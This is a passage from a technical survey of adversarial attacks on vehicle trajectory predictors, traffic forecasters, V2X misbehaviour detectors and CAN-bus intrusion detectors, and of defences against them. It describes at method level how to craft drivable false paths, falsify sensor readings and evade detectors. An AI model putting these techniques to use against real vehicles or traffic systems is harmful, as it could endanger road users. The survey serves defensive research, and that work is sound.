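Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, objected that some of these tracks were impossible to drive. nuScenes tracks give a position only every half second, and estimates of acceleration and curvature from such sparse points are unreliable. Limits taken from the dataset's own statistics inherit the errors. The highest acceleration in nuScenes, for example, comes out above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. (That figure is not the limit Zhang and colleagues applied, which their appendix gives as 2.55 m/s² for nuScenes. The violations that Cao and colleagues counted concerned the curvature of the path.)

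Their remedy was to alter the driver's controls instead of the positions. They first reconstructed a dense track that passes through the recorded points. They then changed the acceleration a and the curvature κ at each moment and used a kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of how a vehicle moves, to compute the resulting path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, use the same kind of model and write one time step as

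v′ = v + a·Δt
θ′ = θ + v·κ·Δt
x′ = x + v′·cos θ′·Δt
y′ = y + v′·sin θ′·Δt

where v is speed, θ is heading, x and y give the position, and a prime marks the value one step later. As long as the controls stay within a real car's limits, so does the path. The changes can be gentle. An extra 0.5 m/s² of acceleration for two seconds puts the car one metre ahead of its original track (½ × 0.5 × 2²), which uses up the whole position budget of the 2022 attack.

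Cao and colleagues compared the methods on nuScenes with Trajectron++ and a newer predictor, AgentFormer. Between 9% and 14% of the tracks from the earlier method broke the curvature limit. When they corrected how it enforced its limits, most of its effect disappeared. For AgentFormer with a map, the normal ADE was 1.83 metres. The original method raised it to 2.34 metres and the corrected one to only 1.88. Their own attack, AdvDO, never broke the limit and raised it to 3.39 metres. The predictors were therefore vulnerable to drivable paths, although the first evidence of this was partly an artefact. Overall, AdvDO raised the ordinary error measures by more than 50%, and a second set, which weights each error by its influence on the automated car's own plan, by 37%.

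They also connected the predictor to two planners and ran 150 scenes. With a rule-based planner, the car collided in 26 scenes when it followed a six-second plan without revising it, and in 12 when it made a new plan every half second, as a real car would. With a planner that optimises its path over the coming seconds, the car collided in 10 scenes and left the road in 43 without replanning, compared with 7 and 23 with replanning. Frequent replanning prevented about half of these failures. The remaining numbers may be too high, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake or swerve to avoid the car.

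*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make the path less conspicuous. It first searches for the path that most disturbs the predictor, with the sole restriction that no position may move by more than one metre. A simulated driver with a limited steering rate then follows that path, aiming at a point farther ahead at higher speeds. The result is a smooth path that rejoins the vehicle's actual route. Averaged over Trajectron++ and GRIP++ on two datasets, the attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82%. None of its paths needed an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², whereas about 10% of the paths from the 2022 method needed more than 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues give as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. However, both AdvDO and SA-Attack assume that the attacker has the predictor's weights.

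Even when an altered path is drivable, the measured prediction error can be misleading. Researchers normally compare the attacked prediction with the vehicle's next movements in the original recording. Schumann and colleagues point out that the vehicle might no longer be able to make those movements once its earlier path has been changed. For example, an attacker might plan to turn left but want the automated car to predict that they will go straight on. If the altered approach leaves the attacker's vehicle too fast or too far over to turn, it will go straight on, so the prediction is correct, but the usual calculation counts it as a large error. Their method therefore alters the past and future paths together and requires the whole path to remain drivable and keep its original manoeuvre. It also allows a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker follows a real collision course while the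 automated car predicts a safe one.

### Attacks with less knowledge, and newer predictors

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) works without the predictor's weights or numerical outputs. The attacker learns only whether the prediction is wrong in a chosen way, such as being more than two metres too far to the left. The search starts from a randomly altered track that already produces this error but may be far from the original. It then repeatedly tries a step sideways, at the same distance from the original track, and a step towards the original, keeping each step only if the error remains. This eventually finds a track close to the original that only just produces the error.

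With a threshold of two metres for sideways errors and three metres for errors forwards or backwards, the attack succeeded in 41% to 81% of cases, depending on the predictor and dataset. To count as a success, a track also had to pass a check against a vehicle model. A second version, which aimed for large errors in any direction, multiplied ADE by 1.9 to 4.2. The changes to the track were between 0.12 and 0.45 metres. (Li and colleagues call these figures mean squared errors but give them in metres. If they really are squared, the typical shift is between 0.35 and 0.67 metres.)

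This attack needs only yes-or-no answers, but it is less practical than that suggests. Each scenario allowed 1,000 queries, and the answers depend on the predicted path, which an outsider can't observe. A driver on the road might notice that the other car braked, but can't replay the same two seconds a thousand times. The attacker would need a copy of the prediction software, or a surrogate, to practise on. When Zhang and colleagues designed tracks on one predictor and tried them on another, about 90% raised the second predictor's error. However, that error was only 15.5% to 64.7% of the error on the original predictor, so the attack can lose most of its effect when transferred.

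Maps help protect trajectory predictors from attack. The attack by Li and colleagues succeeded in 78% of cases against Trajectron++ on nuScenes, but in only 41% when the predictor also had a map. The attacker can't change the lanes by swerving, so a predictor that relies partly on them is harder to mislead. This protection depends on a correct map, and the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists an attack that corrupts predictors' maps.

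Li and colleagues published in March 2026 but tested Trajectron++, from 2020, and Grip++, from 2019. The newest predictor in any of these experiments is ADAPT, from 2023. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, attacked ADAPT with the method that keeps both past and future drivable. On recordings from German roundabouts, with a limit of only 0.25 metres, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, while ADAPT's rose from 0.54 to 0.66. But in left turns from a driving simulator, ADAPT's error rose from 1.17 to 1.87 metres, proportionally more than that of Trajectron++. Two predictors and two traffic situations are too few to show whether newer designs are safer. The same paper mentions predictors built on diffusion models and large language models, but the experiments described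 here did not include them. Apart from the simulation with Apollo, the experiments also did not cover the software in commercial automated cars.

### Driving a false path and reporting one

All these attacks assume that the attacker's car actually follows the altered path. Signatures therefore don't prevent them, but the attacker has to drive very precisely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could steer the car exactly along the path. The tests on recorded data leave out both the steering and the sensing, because researchers write the altered positions directly into the predictor's input. A real automated car estimates those positions from camera and lidar data, and its errors could be as large as a shift of 0.2 metres. A trial with placed objects and a test car, covered in a later section, partly fills this gap.

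A participant with valid V2X credentials could instead drive normally and broadcast the crafted path in safety messages. They could then set each position to the centimetre and reach cars that have no view of them. The reported path would have to obey physics only where a receiver checks whether movements are plausible, and making it smooth would help it pass those checks. A receiver with a clear view could still detect the false report by comparing the reported positions with what its camera shows, whereas a path that the attacker has really driven matches in every sensor.

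*Federated Learning-based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction against Cyberattacks* (Wang and Yan, 2023) tests a predictor that works from reported positions. Each vehicle trains a recurrent network on the messages it receives, including the strength of the radio signal. The network outputs the sender's next five positions and a label for the type of attack, if any. A roadside unit combines the vehicles' networks into one. The data come from VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated misbehaviour. Between 25% and 75% of the surrounding vehicles report one of five types of false position: a fixed point, a random point, the true position plus a fixed offset, the true position plus a random offset, or a sudden stop.

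FL-TP gives less weight to networks from vehicles whose training data contained more attacks. With 20 vehicles and 75% attackers, its prediction error was 21.4, compared with 54.7 for ordinary federated averaging and 47.5 for a single network trained centrally. With only 25% attackers, FL-TP's error was 21.5, so the extra false messages did not noticeably increase the error at that traffic density.

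The results don't show how FL-TP would fare against a capable adversary. The five kinds of false report are crude, and nobody optimised them against the network, so an attacker who did could probably cause larger errors. The weighting formula also uses the number of attack messages in each vehicle's training data, which can be counted in VeReMi because the messages are labelled, unlike those in real traffic. Wang and Yan give no unit for the prediction error. If it is metres, the predictor is off by several lane widths even at its best, which would be far too much for a braking decision.

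### Defences and their cost

Tracks from the 2022 attack change acceleration unusually often, so the simplest defence is to smooth them. Zhang and colleagues replaced each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If an attacker shifts three successive positions by −0.6, +0.6 and −0.6 metres, the middle one is shifted by only −0.2 metres after averaging. But if the shifts are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, the middle one stays at 0.5. Smoothing therefore works against jerky tracks but does little against smooth ones, which SA-Attack is designed to produce. In the example with the hidden lane change, the crafted path was smooth and the defence failed.

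Smoothing the tracks makes normal predictions less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed every track only at the time of use, the error under attack fell by 13%, but the error on normal tracks rose by 28%. Smoothing during training as well, with random shifts added to half of the training tracks, worked better, cutting the error under attack by 26% (the paper's introduction gives 28%) and raising the normal error by 11%. They assumed throughout that the attacker knows about the defence and designs the path accordingly, which makes these figures more credible than results from tests against an attacker unaware of the defence.

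They also tried smoothing only suspicious tracks, which they identified by their varying acceleration. The detector caught 88% of the adversarial tracks but also flagged 27% of the normal ones. If one track in a thousand were adversarial, it would flag about 270 normal tracks per thousand. Here an alarm only triggers smoothing, but that many false alarms would be intolerable if the car braked or reported the driver each time. Smoothing only the flagged tracks cut the error under attack by 12% and raised the error without an attack by 6%.

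In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the track, adds random noise to each, runs the predictor on all of them and averages the results. The noise weakens attacks that depend on an exact combination of shifts. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues used 20 copies and added the noise either to the positions or to the controls. The benefit varied widely. For Trajectron++ on the roundabout data, position noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres cut the error under attack by more than two thirds. In the simulated left turns, against an attacker with a limit of one metre, the same noise cut it only from 2.06 to 2.02 metres.

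In adversarial training, the defender computes an attack on the training tracks and trains the predictor to forecast the correct movement despite it. The attacks have to be realistic. Cao and colleagues report that training on AdvDO's tracks raised robustness by 54%, while training on tracks from the 2022 method gave a much worse result.

Jiao and colleagues extended this with semi-supervised semantics-guided adversarial training (SSAT). It makes one part of the network represent whether the vehicle intends to go straight, left or right, and another part represent the time gap to the vehicle in front. Where the true values can be found in the data, training corrects those parts directly, so an attack has to overcome a recognised manoeuvre as well as a list of coordinates. Across three datasets and three types of attack, SSAT cut the error by 32% to 73%. It also did better than ordinary adversarial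 training against types of attack not used in training.

The table gives some of these results as ADE in metres. The first four rows come from the experiments by Jiao and colleagues, which used a position limit of one metre. The last two come from the tests of randomised smoothing, which used a limit of 0.25 metres, so the two groups are not comparable.

| Defence | Predictor and data | Error under attack, without → with defence | Error on normal tracks, without → with defence |
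|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing at the time of use | LaneGCN, Argoverse 2 | 4.52 → 3.51 | 0.79 → 1.23 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | LaneGCN, Argoverse 2 | 4.52 → 3.67 | 0.79 → 1.06 |
| SSAT | LaneGCN, Argoverse 2 | 4.52 → 2.67 | 0.79 → 1.20 |
| SSAT with attacked and normal tracks mixed | LaneGCN, Argoverse 2 | 4.52 → 3.33 | 0.79 → 1.07 |
| Randomised smoothing of positions | Trajectron++, roundabouts | 4.99 → 1.41 | 0.12 → 0.34 |
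| Randomised smoothing of controls | ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.54 → 0.49 |

In the last row, the defence did not increase the error on normal tracks, but the attack had done little damage there anyway. In every other row, the error on normal tracks rose by between a third and almost 200%. SSAT reduces the error by 1.85 metres on each attacked track and adds 0.41 metres on each normal one, so it lowers the average error only if more than about 18% of tracks are attacks (0.41 / (0.41 + 1.85)). No road has anything like that share of malicious drivers. A carmaker could still reasonably accept the extra error on normal tracks, because a rare error of four or five metres may cause a crash, while an extra 40 centimetres usually won't. To decide, it would need to know how often each error leads to a collision or a hard brake, which displacement error doesn't measure.

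## Tests on recorded traffic data: falsified sensors and wrong congestion forecasts

Traffic forecasting models predict the speed or flow (the number of vehicles passing in a fixed time) at hundreds of road sensors. A wrong forecast does harm only if a navigation service, a control centre or a driver acts on it.

### How a false reading spreads

Most of the forecasting models that researchers have attacked are graph neural networks. The graph has a node for each sensor and a weighted edge between sensors that are close together on the road network. Each graph layer combines a sensor's value with those of its neighbours, and other layers detect patterns over time.

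Suppose the forecast for sensor B is 0.6B + 0.3A + 0.1C, where A and C are its neighbours and all three sensors read 60 km/h. The forecast is then 60 km/h. If an attacker lowers A's reading to 20 km/h, B's forecast falls by 0.3 × 40 = 12 km/h, although the attacker has not changed B's own reading. If a second layer gives B's value a weight of 0.3 in the forecast for a sensor farther along, that forecast falls by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 km/h.

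The forecast error from a falsified sensor fades with distance and can't spread across more edges than the neural network has graph layers. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved this limit in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* and found that altering one sensor mainly affected forecasts within one or two edges of it. That can still include many sensors, because the average sensor in their Los Angeles graph has 14 neighbours. Many forecasting models also predict five minutes ahead and then use the result as input for the next five minutes, which spreads the error farther each time.

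### Attacking without the correct answer

The attacks described so far push a model's output away from the correct answer. An attacker who wants to spoil an 11:30 forecast of the speed at 11:35 doesn't have the correct answer, because the traffic hasn't arrived yet.

*Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, 2021) replaces the actual future speed with a crude guess. If a sensor's current speed is below the dataset average, the attack pushes its forecast towards the highest recorded speed; otherwise, it pushes the forecast towards the lowest. The attacker only has to guess which side of the average the traffic will be on, and that rarely changes within a few minutes.

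The attack then alters the readings of a single sensor. To find the best one, a program computes one fixed change and tests it on different sensors, counting how many forecasts go wrong by more than 5 km/h. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines promising candidates into new ones, to avoid testing every sensor. The program then computes new false readings for the chosen sensor as the traffic changes.

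The attack raised the percentage error of three forecasting models by 15% to 17% in tests with 200 Californian detectors, changes of at most 15 km/h and forecasts 15 minutes ahead. These increases are relative, so a 5% error would become about 5.8%. The error rose by more than 30% at around a tenth of the sensors. Random noise of the same size at the same sensor raised the overall error by at most 2.3%. Altering the sensor with the most connections raised it by at most 5.7%, possibly because readings from its many neighbours dilute the false one.

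The attacker needs the forecasting model's weights and control of the sensor's readings. The paper suggests that a hacker could also falsify the readings by driving past the sensor, but one car has little effect on the average speed on a busy road. If 100 vehicles pass in five minutes and one drives 60 km/h slower than the rest, the average falls by 0.6 km/h, unless the cars behind have to slow down too.

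### Altering many sensors

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, let the attacker alter 10% of the sensors and choose a new set at each moment. Their main version, which they call grey-box, gives the attacker the forecaster and its past inputs but not the future speeds. It works as follows:

1. The attacker estimates the latest readings, which may not have arrived yet, from earlier ones.
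2. They run the forecaster and add a small random amount to its output. The result stands in for the true future speeds. (Without the random amount, the error would start at zero and its gradient would give no direction.)
3. They compute how strongly the error responds to each sensor's readings and select the most sensitive 10%.
4. They alter only those sensors by projected gradient descent, in five steps.

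The attack budget is half of the normalised speed range. If recorded speeds run from 0 to 70 mph, the attacker may alter a reading by up to 35 mph, which is a large change.

The mean absolute error (MAE) of the forecaster Graph WaveNet rose under attack from 1.98 to 6.13 mph on PEMS-BAY, a dataset from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is an increase of about 210%, but the paper reports a 67.8% degradation because it divides the increase by the error under attack instead of the original error. On METR-LA, from 207 sensors in Los Angeles, the MAE rose only from 6.35 to 7.94, but the forecasts were already poor before the attack. When the attacker designed the false readings on a surrogate model instead of Graph WaveNet itself, the PEMS-BAY error still reached 4.56 mph.

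Choosing the sensors carefully made little difference, since the same method raised the error to 6.13 mph with those sensors and to 5.90 mph with randomly chosen ones. Changing the selection at each moment also makes the attack less practical than its title suggests, because the attacker must already control every sensor they might select. Someone who had taken over the server that collects the readings could do this, but they could alter all the readings anyway.

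Zhu and colleagues' attack does not use the forecaster's weights. Their program gets one forecast with a random pattern of changes added to the input and another with the same pattern subtracted, then estimates the gradient from the difference between the two. It repeats this up to 30,000 times, so attacking one set of readings can take 60,000 queries, and the readings are out of date after five minutes. The program could change each speed to anything from zero to one and a half times its true value. Across three forecasters, the average forecast changed by 4 to 13 km/h in Los Angeles and by 12 to 33 km/h in Hong Kong.

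They suggest that Hong Kong's more changeable traffic explains the difference. The way they set the attack budget may also contribute. Altering a sensor uses one unit of the budget for each of its neighbours, and the attacker has 50 units. That is enough to alter about 25 average roads in Hong Kong, where a road has two neighbours on average, but only three or four average sensors in Los Angeles.

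### Deep and simple forecasters

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, Poudel and Li (2021) compared two graph networks, GCGRNN and DCRNN, with two older methods. The attacker submits 9,157 sets of readings to a forecaster, trains a surrogate model on the resulting forecasts, and uses the surrogate to design small changes to the readings of all 150 sensors. An outsider couldn't do this with an ordinary navigation app, which doesn't let users submit readings for a whole city.

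The tests used hourly vehicle flows from Los Angeles and measured forecast error as root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight. The fast gradient sign method raised the RMSE of GCGRNN from 530 to 670, or 26%, and that of DCRNN from 770 to 1,186, or 54%. The RMSE of linear regression, a weighted sum of past readings, rose by only 2.5%, from 1,870 to 1,917. The RMSE of the historical average stayed at 935 because this method uses flows from the same hour in previous weeks, not current readings.

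Poudel and Li conclude that the traditional methods are more robust. Linear regression looks robust mostly because the comparison uses percentage increases in error. Its mean squared error rose by about 176,000, slightly more than GCGRNN's 168,000, but its error was already so large that the percentage increase was small. GCGRNN under attack was still more accurate than either traditional method without one. The historical average doesn't use current readings, so false ones can't affect it, but it also can't respond to a crash. It was more accurate than DCRNN under attack, and it could serve as a fallback when an operator suspects the sensors.

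### Attacks on a chosen road

Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that these earlier tests measured the wrong thing, because someone who wants to divert traffic from one road has no use for a slightly worse forecast across a whole city. Such an attacker would also control only a few sensors and lack the forecasting model's weights. Zhang therefore measures the error on a corridor of five connected sensors.

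The false readings in this attack imitate a traffic jam. A program chooses them to bring the corridor's forecast close to a low target speed, with penalties for altering too many readings, for differing from neighbouring sensors' readings and for changing abruptly over time. For three successive readings, the last penalty is the size of z₃ − 2z₂ + z₁, so a steady decline (60, 50, 40) scores 0 and a sudden drop (60, 60, 40) scores 20. The attack sets no fixed limit on how far a reading may move. The attacker also alters the sensors next to the corridor, so compromising five sensors would not be enough.

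Without a defence, this attack raised Graph WaveNet's error on a PEMS-BAY corridor from about 2 to 41 mph. If no other forecast changed, the average error over all 325 sensors would rise by only 0.6 mph. Some of the other errors are unrealistically large. One forecasting model had an average error of 105 mph in Los Angeles, which requires forecasts below zero or far above normal freeway speeds. An operator could reduce such errors just by limiting forecasts to possible speeds.

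The table compares the main results, which use different measures and so don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Sensors altered | Limit on changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatially focused attack, 2021 | Weights | 1 of 200 | 15 km/h | Percentage error up 15–17% |
| Grey-box attack, 2022, PEMS-BAY | Weights, past readings | 10% of 325 | Half the speed range | MAE 1.98 → 6.13 mph |
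| Same attack with a surrogate | Past readings | 10% of 325 | Half the speed range | MAE 1.98 → 4.56 mph |
| Zhu and colleagues, Los Angeles | Answers to queries | Total cost of 50 | Zero to 1.5 times the true speed | Forecast changes by 4–13 km/h |
| Poudel and Li, DCRNN | Answers to queries | All 150 | 0.2 standard deviations | RMSE 770 → 1,186 |
| Zhang, Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | Weights | Corridor of 5 and its neighbours | Plausible readings | Corridor MAE about 2 → 41 mph |

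The largest forecast errors in Zhang come from white-box tests, where the attacker knows the model's weights, although the paper's threat model excludes that knowledge. In a separate test with a smaller perturbation budget, false readings designed using one type of forecaster also raised the corridor error of every other type, but by less.

The attacks have changed more than the forecasters since 2022. The five forecasting models Zhang attacked all date from 2018 to 2020. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tests a newer type of forecaster, Spacetime, a state-space model that carries a compact summary of past readings from one step to the next. On a San Francisco traffic dataset, the attack raised Spacetime's mean absolute error from 0.012 to 0.069. Fine-tuning on attacked data reduced the error under attack only to 0.065. Researchers have also studied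 poisoning the training data of transport models, as in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025).

### Defences

In *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) found that adversarial training worked better when it falsified readings at a few changing sensors than when it altered most of them at once. In their method, RDAT, a second network learns to pick the 10% of sensors where false readings would do the most damage to the forecast. The forecasting model also learns to match its own output from the previous round of training, so that it stays resistant to earlier attacks.

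In the test, the attacker altered 20% of the sensors. On PEMS-BAY, this raised the mean absolute error from 1.78 to 7.82 mph without a defence, but only from 1.80 to 2.09 mph with RDAT. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error under attack to 2.20 mph, so most of the benefit came simply from training on attacks. On PEMS-D4, which records traffic flow, RDAT cut the error under attack from 106 to 28 vehicles per five minutes, but raised the error without an attack from 22.4 to 24.4.

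RDAT was much less effective against false readings that imitate congestion. In Zhang's tests on 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset, the corridor error rose in five, fell by less than 10% in another five, and fell by 14% to 63% in the rest. A forecaster that learns to ignore a smooth, plausible slowdown may also ignore a real jam.

Zhang's own defence, VetTraffic, adds a detector to a forecaster already trained on congestion-shaped attacks. The detector compares each sensor's reading with those upstream and downstream, checks how it changes over time, and gives the sensor a suspicion score. The forecaster receives both the score and the original reading, so it can rely more on neighbouring sensors when the score is high. Replacing a suspicious reading with the neighbours' average would fail if the attacker had altered those sensors too.

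| Corridor error under attack (mph) | No defence | RDAT | Training on this attack | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |

VetTraffic beat training on the attack alone in 13 of the 15 combinations, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal data. But most of the improvement came from that training, and the remaining errors are large. The error rose from 5.1 to 23.8 when the number of attack steps went from 10 to 80; Zhang's standard attack takes 40. The detector also generalises less well than the paper claims. When the attacker altered sensors up to three edges from the corridor instead of one, STGCN's error with VetTraffic rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph on PEMS-BAY,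 almost as high as the 34.8 mph without the detector.

The detector flagged 62% to 100% of the attacks and none of the slowest quarter of normal readings, so false alarms appear rare. But that quarter is probably mostly everyday congestion. A sudden closure or crash might look more like an attack, and Zhang acknowledges that the detector could flag a genuine event.

### From forecast error to delay

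None of these experiments connects a forecaster to a route planner, a signal plan or simulated drivers. The spatially focused attack paper warns of a "city-scale breakdown" but measures only forecast error. Zhu and colleagues describe possible harm to navigation, connected vehicles, ride-hailing dispatch and traffic management but test none of it. Poudel and Li leave the effect on vehicle navigation to future work.

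Zhang also calculates travel time. The attacker lowers the readings on a five-mile corridor from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, while the true speed is 68.1 mph. An undefended forecaster predicts 31 mph, which would increase the predicted journey from 4.4 to 9.7 minutes. A forecaster trained on the attack predicts 53.9 mph, which adds 26% to the journey, or a little over a minute. Zhang states that the 26% increase is enough to trigger rerouting but doesn't run a route planner to check. With VetTraffic, the forecast is 60.3 mph and the predicted journey is 5.0 minutes.

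Whether drivers divert depends on the alternative route. If it takes seven minutes, a planner that picks the quickest route would keep them on the corridor at a forecast of 53.9 mph but divert them at 31 mph. Each diverted driver would lose 2.6 minutes, and more if the extra traffic slowed the other route. Drivers who stayed on the corridor might have a faster journey. The total delay depends on how many drivers follow the advice and how much spare capacity the other road has, neither of which is in the recorded data. The attacker would also have to keep falsifying readings as new ones arrived every five minutes. Later sections cover false congestion in a real navigation service and false reports to a signal controller, which cause delay more directly.

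## Tests of the detectors that guard vehicle networks

Misbehaviour detectors for V2X messages and intrusion detectors for the CAN bus are meant to catch false data before a vehicle or roadside computer acts on it. An attacker who can evade one gets false data past a defence that protects many other components.

### What the detectors check

*A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond Vehicular Networks* (Boualouache and Engel, 2022) divides misbehaviour detectors into those that check the sender's behaviour, those that check the data itself, and those that do both. It counts faults as well as attacks as misbehaviour, so a car with a broken sensor can also trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the receiver can ignore the sender or report it to the authority that revokes certificates.

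A CAN frame carries an identifier, a length and a payload of up to eight bytes of data. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) examines 53 intrusion detectors, which look for anomalies in the payloads, in the timing of the senders' clocks or in other characteristics of the sending units. The right detector depends on the attack. *In-vehicle network intrusion detection systems* (Luo et al., 2023) explains that an attacker who injects frames while the real sender keeps transmitting raises the number of frames on the bus, which is easy to notice. In a masquerade attack, the attacker first silences the real sender and then transmits false frames at the usual intervals. The timing looks normal, so the detector has to check the payload.

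There is no standard response when a detector raises an alarm on the CAN bus. Luo et al. describe these detectors mainly as monitors that reveal suspicious activity and provide evidence. A car that automatically discarded every flagged frame might drop a genuine braking command.

### The VeReMi dataset

van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published a dataset on which researchers could compare misbehaviour detectors. Its labelled message logs come from simulated traffic and cover five attacks in which vehicles report false positions. A later extension added false speeds, delayed messages, floods of messages and sensor faults. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a newer version, VeReMi NextGen, with 15 attacks on European messages, several driver profiles and a fixed division into training and test data.

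The false senders in VeReMi do not try to avoid detection. A car that reports a new random speed in every message is easy to catch, so a high score on VeReMi is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who adapts to it.

### What an attacker has to preserve

A false message has to keep the right format, agree with the laws of motion and with earlier messages, and still do the harm the attacker wants. These requirements often conflict. An image, by contrast, is still valid after someone changes a few pixels.

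An attacker travelling at 100 km/h who wants the cars behind to brake hard might report a sudden stop. A detector can flag this because no car stops instantly. The attacker could instead report a physically possible deceleration of 3 m/s², but the reported car would then take over nine seconds to stop. This message would get past the detector, but it would give the cars behind plenty of time to slow down.

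On the CAN bus, the size of a change to a byte does not reliably indicate its effect. If two bytes together encode one number, adding 5 to the first byte raises the number by 5 × 256 = 1,280, while adding 5 to the second raises it by 5. If one bit of a byte switches a light on, adding 1 to that byte may switch the light off. Some payloads also contain a counter or checksum, and a receiver may reject the frame if the attacker doesn't update it.

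### Hiding false values in missing data

A detector rarely has complete data, because buildings block radio signals, packets get lost and sensors fail. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested whether an attacker could exploit these gaps. Their detector runs on an edge server and was designed to cope with missing data. It uses a window of recent safety messages and its own earlier verdicts to label the current message genuine or false. During training, it loses more reward for missing a false message than for raising a false alarm. Sedar and Kalalas compared it with XGBoost, a large set of decision trees that receives the same window as one long list of numbers.

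They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of false messages that the detector catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gaps alone can do serious damage. When Sedar and Kalalas deleted 20% of the values in VeReMi at random, the F1 score for vehicles that report a constant position fell from 0.98 to 0.58. (One passage of the paper gives 0.88, but the results table and a later passage give 0.58.)

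In their first attack, the attacker fills gaps that already exist. The attacker doesn't know the network's weights but knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature in honest traffic. For the features that vary most, the attacker inserts

μ + sign(μ) · k · σ

where k sets how far the value lies from the mean. Such a value is unremarkable because honest values of these features also vary widely.

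The table gives results for vehicles that report random speeds, the only misbehaviour in this test. In each pair, the first F1 score is for gaps alone and the second is for gaps that the attacker filled. In the last two rows, the probability that a value was missing depended on other values in the data.

| Missing values | F1, reinforcement learning | Attack success | F1, XGBoost | Attack success |
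|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, at random | 0.95 → 0.83 | 72% | 0.97 → 0.97 | 5% |
| 20%, at random | 0.77 → 0.88 | 58% | 0.80 → 0.74 | 35% |
| 1%, dependent on other values | 0.95 → 0.81 | 74% | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.3% |
| 20%, dependent on other values | 0.81 → 0.78 | 78% | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.4% |

The attack succeeded far more often against the reinforcement-learning detector. Sedar and Kalalas attribute this to that detector's reliance on the order of messages, whereas XGBoost treats each window separately. The paper describes the success rate as the share of attempts that evade detection, but doesn't say which messages count as attempts. The 78% in the last row presumably refers to a smaller group than all false messages, such as those the attacker altered. Even with perfect precision, the F1 score of 0.78 in that row requires a recall of at least 0.64, so the detector missed at most 36% of all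 false messages.

The measured effect of the attack also depends on the baseline. The paper compares the attacked detector with one that has complete data and an F1 score of 1.00. When 1% of the values were missing, the detector scored considerably lower with the attacker's values than with gaps alone, but when 20% were missing at random, it scored higher with the attacker's values (0.88) than with the gaps (0.77).

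In the second attack, the attacker starts with complete data, suppresses some of the features and replaces them with values 1.8 to 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. At the highest intensity, the F1 score of the reinforcement-learning detector fell from 1.00 to 0.93, while that of XGBoost, which had resisted the first attack better, fell from 0.98 to 0.83. Almost all of XGBoost's loss occurred when the intensity rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

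Both attacks exist only as changes to features in recorded data. An attacker can choose the values in its own messages, but a gap caused by a lost packet appears at the receiver, so the attacker would need access to the edge server's data to fill it. The changes might also undo the attack they are meant to hide. The false information in this test is the speed, and if the attacker replaces it with an ordinary value, the message may no longer mislead anyone. Sedar and Kalalas did not test any defences and left adversarial training to future work.

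### Altered frames on the CAN bus

In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) took more care to keep the altered data usable. They attacked six neural networks that learn what normal payloads look like. Four predict the next frame from the previous 39, and the other two, FFNN and CANdito, compress the data and reconstruct it. The anomaly score is the difference between the network's output and the actual payload, and the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

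The attacker controls a unit on the bus and starts from a finished sequence of malicious frames. A program computes the gradient of the anomaly score and shifts the signals in those frames to lower the score. After each step, it rounds the signals to values that a frame can hold. It stops when the score drops below the threshold and never alters frames from uncompromised units.

The table shows the share of malicious frames that each detector flagged in one masquerade attack, in which the attacker gradually moves a single signal to a new value over 25 frames. In the third column, the attacker knows the detector's weights. In the last two columns, the attacker designed the changes on a surrogate, a four-layer recurrent network ("long LSTM") trained on either the detector's own training data or separate data.

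| Detector | No evasion | Known weights | Surrogate, same data | Surrogate, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFNN | 43% | 7% | 24% | 27% |
| CANdito | 78% | 65% | 62% | 71% |
| Short LSTM | 63% | 17% | 36% | 48% |
| Long LSTM | 63% | 12% | – | 48% |
| Short GRU | 62% | 14% | 39% | 49% |
| Long GRU | 62% | 17% | 37% | 48% |

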